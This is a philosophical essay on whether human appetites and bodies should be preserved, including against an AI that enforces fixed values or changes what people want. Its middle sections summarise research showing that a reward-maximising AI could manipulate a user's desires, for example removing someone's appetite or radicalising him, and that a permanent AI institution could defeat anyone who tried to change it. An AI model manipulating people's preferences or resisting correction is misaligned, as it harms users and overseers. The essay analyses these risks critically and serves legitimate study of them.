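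In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments on which parts of the mind people treat as essential to identity. In one, participants imagined a pill that altered a single trait and judged how much the person who took it had changed. In another, they imagined meeting a friend after 40 years apart. Across the experiments, moral traits mattered more than any other mental faculty. Memories also mattered, particularly emotional and autobiographical ones, while basic perception mattered about as little as physical features.

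In a study published in 2015, the same two researchers asked about real illnesses instead of imaginary pills. They questioned 248 people whose relatives had a neurodegenerative disease. Changes in a patient's moral character had the largest effect on whether the family felt he was still the same person, and memory loss had surprisingly little effect.

Neither team asked whether people would keep hunger or sexual desire, so the results bear on appetites only indirectly. If people regard hunger as a bodily signal, like eyesight, they may feel free to adjust it. Sexual desire is harder to classify because it affects how people treat those they love, and Gordon, the cancer patient, described its loss as a change in identity. Calling a trait essential also doesn't mean wanting to keep it, since a cruel man may be recognisably himself because of his cruelty and still be better off without it.

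### Desires that evolution installed

Some people would edit their appetites because those appetites came from evolution. In a LessWrong discussion of self-modifying minds, one commenter said he wouldn't leave his brain's reward system wired to eating, sex and the other things evolution had made him want. Another replied that evolution had produced the first commenter's moral feelings in the same way, and that he was making an arbitrary exception for them.

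The first commenter accepted the consequence. He said morality wasn't a terminal value for him either, and that if he could turn off his squeamishness about terrible acts and saw some value in committing them, he probably would. He added that he had no plans to do so in his current condition. His position is consistent, but few people who dislike their appetites would accept that consequence to get rid of them.

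His argument depends on the premise that a desire has no claim on us if evolution gave us it for purposes we don't share. That premise would rule out hunger and lust, but also sympathy, curiosity and the love of children. It might even rule out the wish to be rational, which presumably helped our ancestors to survive. Since the argument rules out everything, it gives us no basis for choosing which desires to keep.

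A more careful version is only that some appetites, such as Nadia's hunger, no longer serve their evolutionary purpose. Goetz's contraception example counts against it, because the couple's enjoyment of sex doesn't depend on its evolutionary purpose either.

Someone might defend the exception for morality on the grounds that people can check their moral feelings by reasoning. Peter Singer has argued along these lines that evolution explains many of our intuitions about whom to help, such as a strong preference for those nearby, while the principle that everyone's good matters equally rests on reason. If he is right, some moral convictions have support that hunger lacks. But the principle doesn't imply that people should get rid of hunger. If some people's good includes enjoying their dinner, the principle counts in favour of that enjoyment.

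Evolutionary explanations arguably threaten moral beliefs more than appetites. If someone learns that she believes cruelty is wrong only because that belief helped her ancestors cooperate, she may wonder whether it is true, but she can't wonder this about her hunger, which isn't true or false. She may still have good reasons to edit her hunger, such as disliking it, finding that it interrupts her work or wishing to be free of it. These reasons would be equally good if her hunger had no evolutionary history.

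## An AI that enforces a fixed set of human values

People who can edit themselves may end up with values very different from the ones they started with. Someone who disliked that prospect might want to build an AI that kept to a fixed set of human values and had the power to enforce them forever. Human values presumably include a liking for food and sex, but this doesn't by itself imply that the AI would have to preserve human bodies forever.

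### From fixed values to permanent bodies

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The AI holds a set of human values, *V*, fixed for ever.
2. *V* contains embodied desires, such as those for food and sex.
3. These desires are unconditional, so they still count when nobody has them any longer.
4. Their objects are biological events, such as a living organism digesting a meal.
5. *V* covers future people as well as people now alive.
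6. Nothing else in *V* outweighs these desires.
7. The AI must therefore preserve human bodies indefinitely.

Phil Goetz thought that liking sugar is a true human value, and his complaint about a "rest home for humans" is close to the conclusion. But he did not argue that appetites are unconditional or that only a living body can satisfy them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition lets humanity's values change, so he did not propose holding *V* fixed.

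If the AI lets *V* change, bodies last for as long as people want what only bodies can provide. That might still be forever, but only if each generation keeps wanting it.

Suppose instead that *V* is fixed but contains no embodied desires. People's values today plainly do include such desires, but the builders might give the machine extrapolated values. Reflection might have removed the craving for food from these and kept the enjoyment, roughly as appetite-suppressing drugs do for some patients. The machine would then protect only the enjoyment.

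If the desires are conditional, as Parfit's account of thirst suggests, the AI must feed hungry people but has no reason to keep them hungry. The claim that plain appetites are unconditional seems to be the weakest premise in the argument, and it would have odd results if it were true. A woman of thirty might want to eat a good dinner every evening of her life, whether or not she goes on wanting it. If she lost her appetite at sixty and didn't miss it, an AI that enforced her earlier desire would have to restore her hunger or keep bringing her dinners she didn't want. The AI could instead hold fixed someone's unconditional wish to remain a creature who eats, but then the reason for keeping her body would have little to do with hunger.

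The things people desire may not be biological either. If a simulated body like Nadia's can satisfy these desires, the AI would have to preserve minds and something to run them on, but not biological bodies.

If *V* covers only people now alive, the AI must look after their bodies until they die, which could be a very long time with good enough medicine, but it doesn't have to create new people to replace them. The premise about future people is also ambiguous. It might mean that the AI must feed any hungry people who exist in the future, or that it must ensure that future people exist. Similarly, a couple can intend to feed any children they have without promising to have children. The argument needs the second reading, but an ordinary desire to eat doesn't support it, because it is a desire for food for oneself.

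Finally, something else in *V* may outweigh the embodied desires. Suppose some amount of energy can support either one person with a living body or 1,000 emulated people. If each life is worth 10 and eating with a living body adds 5, the person with a body is worth 15 and the emulated people are worth 10,000 in total. A machine that added up value this way would leave nobody with a body, unless its builders forbade it to trade bodies away no matter how much value it gained. Few people protect their own meals so strictly, since most will skip lunch to catch a train.

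Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish how many human bodies the AI must keep. After the present generation had died, a village of people who get hungry might be enough.

### From feeding people to keeping them hungry

Small changes to an instruction about hunger would produce very different machines.

| Instruction to the AI | May it remove someone's appetite? | May a person give up her body? | Must it create new people? |
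|---|---|---|---|
| Feed whoever is hungry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feed whoever is hungry, and change nobody's appetite without consent | Only with consent | Yes | No |
| Keep everyone now alive able to eat in a living body for as long as they want to | Only with consent | Yes | No |
| Keep everyone now alive hungry and eating in a living body, whatever they come to want | No | No | No |
| Ensure that hungry humans always exist | Yes, if enough others stay hungry | Yes, if enough others keep theirs | Yes, if too few remain |

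A machine instructed to feed whoever is hungry could obey by removing people's appetites instead of giving them food. Requiring people's consent to such changes prevents this but still lets them give up their bodies if they choose.

Only the last instruction requires human bodies to exist forever, regardless of what people want. It restricts most individuals less than the instruction above it, because they may leave their bodies as long as enough others stay. But if the AI must keep 1,000 hungry people in existence and everyone wants to leave, it has to either hold the last 1,000 against their will or create replacements, who can't be asked beforehand whether they agree.

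### How long values could stay fixed

Whether a machine could enforce an instruction "for ever" is partly an engineering question. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work humans do) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and run an institution that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

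Human institutions drift because each generation has to hand its aims to new people, who want different things. An institution staffed by AI could store its values as data, or as whole minds that it consults about new situations. It would keep copies in many places and correct any errors by comparing them.

A calculation in the discussion of their work suggests that storing the values would be fairly easy. Suppose the institution keeps five copies in different places, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, and replaces a lost copy within a day. It loses the values only if all five copies are destroyed on the same day, which has a probability of 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, or about 365 billion days, the chance of losing the values is roughly 0.04%. This assumes the accidents are independent, but a war might destroy all five copies together.

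The institution would also have to go on pursuing its values and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution that once had uncontested military and economic power could probably keep it. The main exceptions they see are meeting a more powerful alien civilisation and eventually running out of usable resources. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, but the institution could move into space before then. If its task was to preserve human bodies, it would have to take people with it or carry the means of making more.

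They claim only that this is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals its founders could never change. A commenter objected that AI systems might keep their stated goal but accept a bad argument about how to achieve it. For example, a machine charged with keeping humans eating could be wrongly convinced that some new creature counted as human. Someone replied that the institution could give its AI systems narrow jobs and let none of them do anything resembling philosophy, but thought this was a bad idea. This restriction would also prevent the institution from noticing that its original instruction was a mistake.

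### When the AI can change what people want

A machine whose goal is to give people whatever they want could keep that goal for a billion years while people's desires changed completely, and the machine itself might cause the change. Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who has written several essays on this problem, explains that the argument about Gandhi's pill does not protect against this, because a machine can alter people's desires without altering its own goal. He compares the machine to someone who regularly replaces his clothes but never changes his aim of wearing the latest fashions.

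*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about food. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy meals. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It is unclear which Alice the assistant should obey. The problem is worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, because soothing her worries about her health may work better than nagging her to eat well. Alice would then end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

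Most methods of training AI assume that a person has one unchanging reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person's state of mind. Let *θₜ* be that state on day *t*, let *aₜ* be what the AI does that day, and let *R* be the resulting score. The AI could judge everything by the desires the person has at the start, *θ₀*, and maximise

*Σ R(aₜ; θ₀)*

or it could judge each day by the desires the person has on that day, and maximise

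*Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)*

A made-up case shows how much depends on the choice. An AI looks after a man called Tom for ten days. Under Tom's current desires, each day the AI feeds him scores 1, and a day without food or appetite scores 0. The AI could instead remove his appetite, which would take the first day. From the second day, Tom would have new desires, under which each day without hunger scores 2.

| What the AI does | Judged by the desires Tom starts with | Judged by the desires he has each day |
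|---|---|---|
| Feeds him for ten days | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Removes his appetite on the first day | 10 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 |

Tom keeps his appetite if a machine follows the desires he starts with, but loses it if a machine follows the desires he has each day. The two machines could do opposite things to him even if they had all the same facts about him.

The length of the period also matters. Over *n* days, feeding Tom scores *n* and removing his appetite scores 2(*n* − 1), so removal scores higher on the day-by-day standard whenever *n* is more than 2. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self scores the first step at −100, but the man he becomes scores each later step at 100, which soon offsets the loss. They find that making an AI more short-sighted can reduce this incentive but can also create new incentives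 to influence people.

The figure of 18 also depends on one unit of satisfaction being worth the same before and after the change. If Tom's new contentment were worth only 1 a day on the old scale, removal would score 9 and feeding would score higher. There is no agreed way to convert between the two scales. Parfit's example of a drug dealer who creates cravings and then satisfies them shows a similar weakness in this kind of scoring.

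Judging by the starting desires protects bad desires as well as good ones, though it may look safer because the AI gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". If Tom had been a compulsive eater on the first day, the AI would have had to keep feeding his compulsion under the same standard.

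Most people would probably want the AI to remove the compulsive eater's craving, although every number in the table could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make an influence look welcome instead of sinister. It may therefore be impossible to determine the right standard from the scores alone. They compare eight possible standards and find that each either rewards influence that people would not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

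One remedy is to require the AI to get Tom's consent before changing him. That would stop it from removing his appetite just because the later Tom would approve. But an AI that is good at changing desires may also be good at getting consent, so the remedy also needs a rule about how the AI may persuade him.

### Lock-in that nobody plans

Values could also become fixed without anyone building a machine to enforce them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary chatbot use could cause this. Developers train a chatbot on what people say, people adopt some of its opinions, and developers train the next version on what those people now say.

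In their mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate some quantity. Each user gathers evidence privately and also hears the chatbot's estimate. The users treat that estimate as independent, but the chatbot learned it partly from them, so they count their own evidence twice. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *λ₁* how far the chatbot trusts each user, and *λ₂* how far each user trusts the chatbot. The group is certain to miss the truth if

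*(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1*

With 100 users and both levels of trust at 0.2, the left-hand side is 4. Each trip from the users to the chatbot and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by four, so it soon outweighs new observations. With both levels at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.25, so the repeated evidence loses weight on each trip and the users reach the right answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. The model also omits checks on the loop, such as users who verify what the chatbot tells them.

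They then simulated 100 people consulting an authority that secretly got its views from them. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played everyone involved. On all four topics tested, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. The result may reflect how one language model imitates people more than how people behave.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what the users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards each of the three times the service switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards a loss of variety after such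 switches, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they are not sure why the drops occurred.

None of this is evidence that a chatbot could fix people's appetites in place. Hunger doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the model assumes that there is a true answer, which may not exist when people decide what to want. The loop might still affect whether people think their appetites are worth keeping. If nearly everyone discussed that question with a few similar AI systems, a small early majority could grow into a consensus. That consensus would be poor evidence that the answer was right, just as one person's conclusion is when it depends on which of two arguments they heard first.

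### Four designs for the machine

Suppose Ruth wants to keep her body and her appetite for as long as she can, while Omar wants to become an emulation and never be hungry again.

The simplest machine enforces a list of values that its designers wrote at the start. If the list requires everyone to live in a human body, Ruth can keep hers, but Omar cannot leave his. If it mentions only pleasure and health, Omar can leave, but the machine may take Ruth's body from her when it finds a way to keep her happy with fewer resources. The designers would be deciding this for people whose choices nobody has faced yet. Dearnaley doubts that opinions from the 2020s about uploading or genetic engineering would be worth following, because people have so little experience of either. He also observes that a list can last only if the machine defeats any descendants who want to change it, and calls this a "posthumous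 veto".

A second kind of machine uses a fixed procedure to find out what people want, as Yudkowsky's proposal does at the start. What happens to Ruth and Omar then depends on the result. Yudkowsky's rule would require much more agreement to impose a narrow future than to forbid one. This would help them both, since either would lose badly if the machine imposed the other's choice on everyone.

Dearnaley has two objections to relying on a procedure. He argues first that nobody could compute the answer very far ahead, because small errors in forecasting a culture's development, as in forecasting the weather, grow until the forecast is useless. The forecast would also have to include everything that future AI systems discover. Second, if the machine keeps updating its answer, humanity may change a great deal through steps that each look sensible at the time. He puts the chance of ending up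 with something we would no longer recognise as human at roughly 50%, which he admits is a guess. A commenter replied that an AI with our values would see the danger and prevent it. Dearnaley answered that the machine would share the values of whoever was alive at each step, and so would have no reason to favour ours.

To stop the drift, Dearnaley tentatively proposed tying the machine's goals to evolved psychology. The machine would serve the values people have at the time and use their evolved instincts to break ties. It would count changes to those values through genetic engineering only if the altered people could survive with Stone Age technology in some natural habitat at least as well as an evolved species. It would not count changes made with implants.

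He tests the rule on two changes to human nature. In the first, people lose the ability to dehumanise their enemies unless their enemies have dehumanised them first. This change passes because a tribe with the new trait could compete with tribes that lacked it. In the second, people remove the genes that, on one theory, make 2% to 4% of humans psychopaths. This change fails because psychopaths would prosper if they reappeared, so the machine would have to keep considering what they would have wanted even after they were gone.

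Removing hunger would surely fail too, since hunter-gatherers who never felt hungry would not last long. That gives Ruth's appetite strong protection. Omar could still leave his body, because Dearnaley restricts how people's values may change, not what they are made of, and counts an emulated person as a product of evolution. But if Omar then deleted his hunger, the machine would still take account of the hunger he would have had. Dearnaley has said that he would give up thirst if a treatment made this safe, because he values it only as a warning, but his rule would give that decision no weight.

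Like Geoffrey Miller's argument about the values of the body, the proposal can explain why people have an appetite but not whether that appetite should count. In a later essay, Dearnaley suggests defining human values as whatever evolutionary psychology finds them to be. For evolved tastes that now do harm, such as the love of sugar and fat, he says the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. His evolutionary definition therefore still relies on extrapolation when people disagree about appetites.

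Dearnaley also has a practical reason for keeping some human bodies. If civilisation collapsed, people who could live as hunter-gatherers could start again. This argument for bodies as insurance doesn't depend on anyone wanting to eat. He accepts that it might not last, since space probes carrying a library of genes could do the same job, as could a modification that wore off when people ran out of pills. Even while the argument holds, it requires only a reasonable number of people like Ruth, so Omar would still be free to go.

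The last design replaces a shared picture of the good life with rules about what people may do to one another. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) imagines kind, law-abiding humans whose main hobby is filling their houses and gardens with paperclips. Their neighbours may find this a waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it's none of their business. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do within their own sphere. He thinks people with different values can share a civilisation if they respect one another's boundaries, and that such respect may be a better guide to the future than finding the right values for a machine to maximise.

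Carlsmith mentions bodily autonomy only briefly, but few things belong more clearly to a person's own sphere than her body. Ruth may keep her body and Omar may leave his without the other's approval, so this design suits them better than any of the others. It still has some fixed values, since the machine must follow the rules about boundaries, but those rules don't require anyone to eat or to stop eating.

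The difficulties begin when one person's choice affects another's. In Carlsmith's story, the paperclip enthusiasts come to own most of the universe by honest means, while everyone else keeps a generous private plot. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their things. Ruth needs land, air and food, so if emulations multiplied and prospered in the same way, she could keep her body only if the rules guaranteed her enough to live on.

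Children are an even harder case. One reader pointed out that parents already tell their children what to eat and make them go to school, and that boundaries alone don't distinguish this from abuse. A machine that respected boundaries would still need a way to decide whether Omar may have a child who has never had a body, or whether Ruth may have one who will be hungry several times a day.

Respecting people's choices also can't guarantee that human bodies will continue to exist. If everyone eventually chose as Omar did, the last human body would disappear without anybody crossing a boundary. Anyone who objected to that would have to argue that human nature deserves protection even from the free choices of the people who have it.

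## Laws and arguments that protect human nature for its own sake

Several philosophers and theologians have argued for protecting human nature whatever people come to want, and one treaty already forbids people to change part of it, even if they want to.

### Inherited genes and the Oviedo Convention

In 1997 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on medicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain. Article 13 allows modifying a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of anyone's descendants.

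The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* presents the article as an answer to concerns about genetic enhancement and inherited engineering. The Council's explanatory report on the treaty goes further, warning that misuse of genetics could endanger the species as well as individuals. The ultimate fear it describes is that someone will deliberately produce people, or whole groups of people, with chosen characteristics. Better techniques might remove safety worries, but they would make this fear more pressing.

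The treaty came into force in 1999 and binds only the states that ratify it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined but ban heritable gene editing under their own laws. A committee began re-examining Article 13 in November 2020. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* records the committee's 2022 decision to clarify the article without changing it. The Council of Europe's *Genome editing* page, which is recent enough to list a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, shows clarifications but no revision, so the 1997 wording still stands.

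Under the clarifications, the article applies to research as well as treatment. Scientists may edit sperm, eggs and embryos in approved research, but nobody may use the results to have a child. What counts as a disease depends on accepted medical standards, such as the World Health Organization's classification. These rules would treat changes to hunger very differently:

| Change | Position under Article 13 |
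|---|---|
| A drug that reduces appetite | Not covered, since it leaves the genome alone |
| Gene therapy for an adult whose hunger never stops because of a brain disorder | Allowed, if it does not aim to change descendants |
| Gene therapy to remove a healthy adult's hunger | Forbidden, since ordinary hunger is not a disease |
| Editing an embryo so that the child never feels hungry | Forbidden |
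| Editing an embryo to free a family of a fatal disease | Forbidden |
| Moving a mind onto a computer | Not covered |

Article 13 therefore protects the inheritance of human genes. But it doesn't require anyone to keep a body or an appetite, or to have children, so Omar could become an emulation without breaking it.

The ban on removing a fatal disease from a family line is the hardest part to defend as protection for human nature. Buchanan argues in *Human nature and enhancement* that altering or even destroying human nature is not wrong in itself, because human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones. He sees no reason to believe that removing some of the bad would endanger the good so much that we must leave everything as it is. The philosophers Groll and Lott cite arrogance as a natural trait that is surely bad for us, and suggest that an inhuman degree of altruism might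 be good.

A defender of human nature might reply that if we changed it, we would lose the standard by which we judge whether a change is good. Buchanan answers that we already use a conception of the good to evaluate human nature. For instance, people condemn cruelty without first checking whether it is natural.

This seems a sound objection to protecting every natural trait, but it is weaker against the claim that we can't yet tell which traits depend on which. Removing a tendency to anger, for example, might also weaken people's willingness to defend their friends. We also have good reason to be stricter about embryos than about adults, because a woman who dislikes an appetite suppressant can stop taking it, while a child with edited genes can't undo her parents' choice so easily and may pass the change on. But this reason is about consent and irreversible mistakes, so it would apply just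 as well to a species whose nature nobody admired, and it supports caution for as long as the mistakes remain likely.

### How strong should an appetite be?

Some people oppose changing human traits because they think any change would make life worse. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a test of whether this is a considered judgement or status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity must say whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present amount is better than the amounts on either side of it. This needs explaining because, according to a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, only a few of the many values a quantity can take can be local optima, meaning values from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

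Suppose the average strength of people's appetite is 100 on some scale, and a safe treatment could permanently raise or lower it. A critic of the treatment says that at 80 people would enjoy their meals less, and at 120 they would think about food all day. Both claims are plausible, but 100 is the best level only if the loss of pleasure and the gain in peace from lowering appetite balance there, rather than at 90 or 105.

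She could answer that farms, restaurants, festivals and family habits have all grown up around an appetite of 100, so any change would disrupt them. This is a better answer than saying that evolution set the level. Evolution set it when people often ran short of food, and it favoured whatever left more descendants, whether or not people enjoyed their lives. That suggests 100 is too high for people with full refrigerators.

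Bostrom and Ord have a second test for this sort of answer. Suppose pollution in the water supply raises everyone's appetite to 120, and doctors return it to 100 with a permanent treatment that lowers it by 20. Years later the pollution clears, and appetites will settle at 80 unless governments intervene. If the critic would let them fall, she can't have objected to an appetite of 80, or to the disruption of getting there, since the disruption is the same. Her original objection was probably status quo bias. If she would want governments to intervene, her preference for 100 is at least consistent, though she still needs to defend it.

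The test does not show that the status quo is always wrong, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet its challenge. The Effective Altruism Forum's *The reversal test* describes it as a tool for decisions about continuous quantities. Appetite is one of these, but having a living body is closer to a yes-or-no matter, so the test suits it less well. The test also has no force against someone who admits that a change would be an improvement and opposes it anyway.

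### Keeping what is already valuable

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that this last position can be reasonable. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. One reason is that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value it contains. Another is that a thing can have a special relation to someone. Cohen had used the same pencil eraser for more than forty years, wearing it from a cube into a rough ball. He would have hated to lose it, even if he could have had another of exactly the same shape and colour.

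Suppose an ancient wood is worth 10 and a developer could replace it with a garden worth 12. Someone who only wants to maximize value will cut down the wood. A conservative of Cohen's kind will keep it, knowing that this gives up 2 units of value. But a review of Cohen's collected essays, *Finding Oneself in the Other*, makes clear that this bias toward existing value is not absolute. If the garden were worth 100, perhaps because it would feed a starving town, the conservative could agree to replace the wood.

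Cohen's argument largely avoids Buchanan's objection because it covers only things that have value, so it gives no reason to conserve cruelty or cancer. It also differs from caution, since a cautious person stops objecting to a change once it has proved safe, whereas Cohen's reason for conserving something still applies when the replacement is certain to be better.

Cohen's argument gives Ruth a reason to keep the body she has, but whether it protects human nature is much less clear. Her body will die, and a new baby is a replacement for it, which someone who values a particular thing doesn't want. For the argument to apply to the species, we would have to treat humanity as a single thing that continues through generations, as a college continues while its members come and go. That is reasonable, but a college can abolish compulsory dinners and remain the same college, and humanity could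 presumably lose its hunger over a thousand years and remain humanity. The argument is therefore stronger against replacing humans with something else than against letting them change gradually.

How long the protection lasts depends on what justifies it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachment to the things that make up their lives, since losing them hurts. On that account, human bodies would lose this protection once nobody was attached to them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems in accounts that rest on people's attitudes and prefers an "object-affecting" account, which considers what happens to the valuable thing itself. This account might still count against letting the last human body disappear, but it would hardly justify forcing Omar to stay in his, because his freedom to leave is valuable too.

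### Values that only humans have reason to hold

Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that people have a strong reason to refuse radical enhancement, by which he means raising important human abilities far beyond anything now possible. His reason is that the value of an experience depends on the species having it. Humans can be right to treasure something that another kind of being would be right to find worthless.

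For example, suppose Ruth loves long dinners with old friends. Radical enhancement might let her follow a thousand conversations at once and remember every word, and her friends' talk might then bore her as a toddler's would bore us. The enhanced Ruth would have other pleasures, perhaps much greater ones by her new standards. But Ruth has to decide whether to be enhanced while she is still human, and the pleasures she would lose are the ones she has reason to care about.

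Agar does not oppose every improvement. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of *Humanity's End*, Agar had earlier defended parents' use of technology to enhance their children, provided that it widened the children's options. In a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, he compares radical enhancement to the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep all their memories but fully accept the aliens' values, so their contentment is no better evidence that the change was good than Gandhi's would be after the murder pill.

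The comparison makes the change look sinister because the new values are bad. Growing up is also a change that the earlier self can't properly judge. A six-year-old boy may be appalled to hear that he will one day prefer conversation to toy trains, but he has no good reason to stay six. Adults are usually open to some change in their values, and most expect to care about different things in thirty years. This openness makes gradual enhancement easier to accept than a sudden transformation, because people can reconsider at each stage. However, the small steps that led Gandhi astray suggest that this doesn't always work.

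Because the values Agar appeals to are relative to a species, his main argument gives Ruth a reason to refuse but gives an existing posthuman no reason to wish she were human. It also doesn't show that Omar is wrong, if he has never cared much about dinner. The argument therefore supports an option to remain human. Agar also worries that radical enhancement might produce beings with a higher moral status than ours, whose interests could then justify sacrificing human ones. If he is right, people who stay human have a claim against anyone who wants to create such beings, and leaving everyone free to choose is not enough.

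### Power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argues that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception, for example, lets one generation decide whether the next will exist, and selective breeding would let it decide what the next is like, without the next generation's agreement. If any generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be subject to that power. They might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have determined how they would want to use them.

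Suppose people in 2100 edit hunger out of the human genome. People in 2200 may know how to put it back, but few of them are likely to want a sensation that nobody alive has felt. The generation of 2100 would have made the choice for them without forbidding anything.

Lewis then turns to the planners, whom he calls the Conditioners. He uses the Chinese word Tao for the moral principles that he believes all the great traditions share. Planners who treated these principles as one more natural fact to redesign would have only their own impulses to guide them, and no reason to prefer one impulse to another except its strength. Those impulses would come from things like heredity, the weather and digestion, so nature would decide what human beings became even after they had conquered it.

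Carlsmith mostly rejects this argument in his essay *On the abolition of man*. He thinks Lewis makes a basic mistake about freedom. Someone who decides to create a man called Bob, knowing what Bob will choose, has also decided to create Bob's motives and reasoning. But Bob's freedom consists of those motives and that reasoning, and he can still use them to make his own decisions. Lewis was in a poor position to deny this, since as a Christian he believed that God made human beings and did not consider God a tyrant for it.

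People who doubt that there is an objective moral law don't have to follow their strongest impulse. They can care about kindness, tolerance and the freedom of people not yet born, and act on this even when they are hungry and tired. Carlsmith still thinks Lewis raises a real question about which ways of influencing future people's values are tyrannical and which are acceptable.

Carlsmith's reply shows that Bob can be free even though someone designed him, but not that the designer was entitled to choose whatever he liked. A parent who had a child edited to love housework would have wronged her, even if she later did it freely. Lewis's warning therefore keeps some force against changes that people make to their descendants, but has much less against changes that adults make to themselves. *The Invention of Man* (2008), a reply to Lewis, predicts that people will one day modify human motivation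 by means other than the eugenics and prenatal conditioning he imagined. An adult who uses such means to reduce her own hunger isn't ruling over a later generation.

The warning also applies to people who want to keep human nature as it is. A generation that made Article 13 permanent would decide what all later people could become, and so would the builders of a machine that enforced today's values. If one generation should not bind the next, the best policy is to avoid anything later people can't undo, whether a change to human nature or a permanent ban on changing it.

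### The body as a gift, and the case for successors

The Catholic Church has become one of the most prominent defenders of embodied humanity. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, treats people as essentially bodily. CAPP-USA's *Antiqua et Nova* quotes a sentence saying that spirit and matter are "not two natures united" but form a single nature together. On this view, a computer running a person's mind would lack something essential to a human being, however well it imitated that person's thoughts.

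The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) criticizes transhumanism and posthumanism. It describes transhumanism as the belief that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and even death. Posthumanism, in its strict sense, denies that there is a human form worth preserving. The commission holds that the body is a gift, and that people should not see it as a prison or as material to be modified. It considers dependence and vulnerability part of every human life. It says humanity needs a relationship with God that saves it, rather than an "evolutionary leap".

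Pope Leo XIV has made the subject central to his papacy, beginning with his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, reports that the Vatican has chosen embracing fragility as the theme of his Lent 2027 message. The announcement describes human limitations as an essential part of our nature as creatures.

All of this is compatible with medicine, since the International Theological Commission also says that people need not resign themselves to every limitation. Calling the body a gift doesn't settle which limitations to accept, because people often alter gifts. Someone who inherits a house, for example, may knock down a wall. The commission answers that this gift comes with a calling from God, but not everyone believes that. Cohen's essay contains a secular counterpart, the idea that we should accept some things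 as given, but this idea doesn't settle which things either. A government that didn't share the commission's theology would need other grounds for a ban. Even within the Church's tradition, protecting the body need not mean protecting its appetites, since Aquinas expected that risen bodies would never eat.

Some people in artificial intelligence hope for nearly the opposite. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasons that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks we can choose to regard these successors as our offspring and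 be proud of them.

Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, just as the inevitability of death doesn't make death good. Sutton's reasoning is also inconclusive. Article 13 shows that many states without a common government can agree to forbid a technology, although far less money was at stake than in artificial intelligence. The cleverest people also don't usually run countries, so greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring power.

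Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, argues that replacing humanity would be desirable if the successor were good enough. His "worthy successor" is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Cohen resisted this kind of replacement, in which something valuable is given up for something worth more. Faggella could reply that Cohen's bias is not absolute and that the gain would be enormous.

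But the gain is a reason to create the successor, and a reason to end humanity only if there isn't room for both. Ruth could keep her body in a universe made up mostly of such beings. She would have more reason to worry about the successor's control. If it determines the future of life, her body lasts only as long as it allows, and a treaty among human governments wouldn't protect her.
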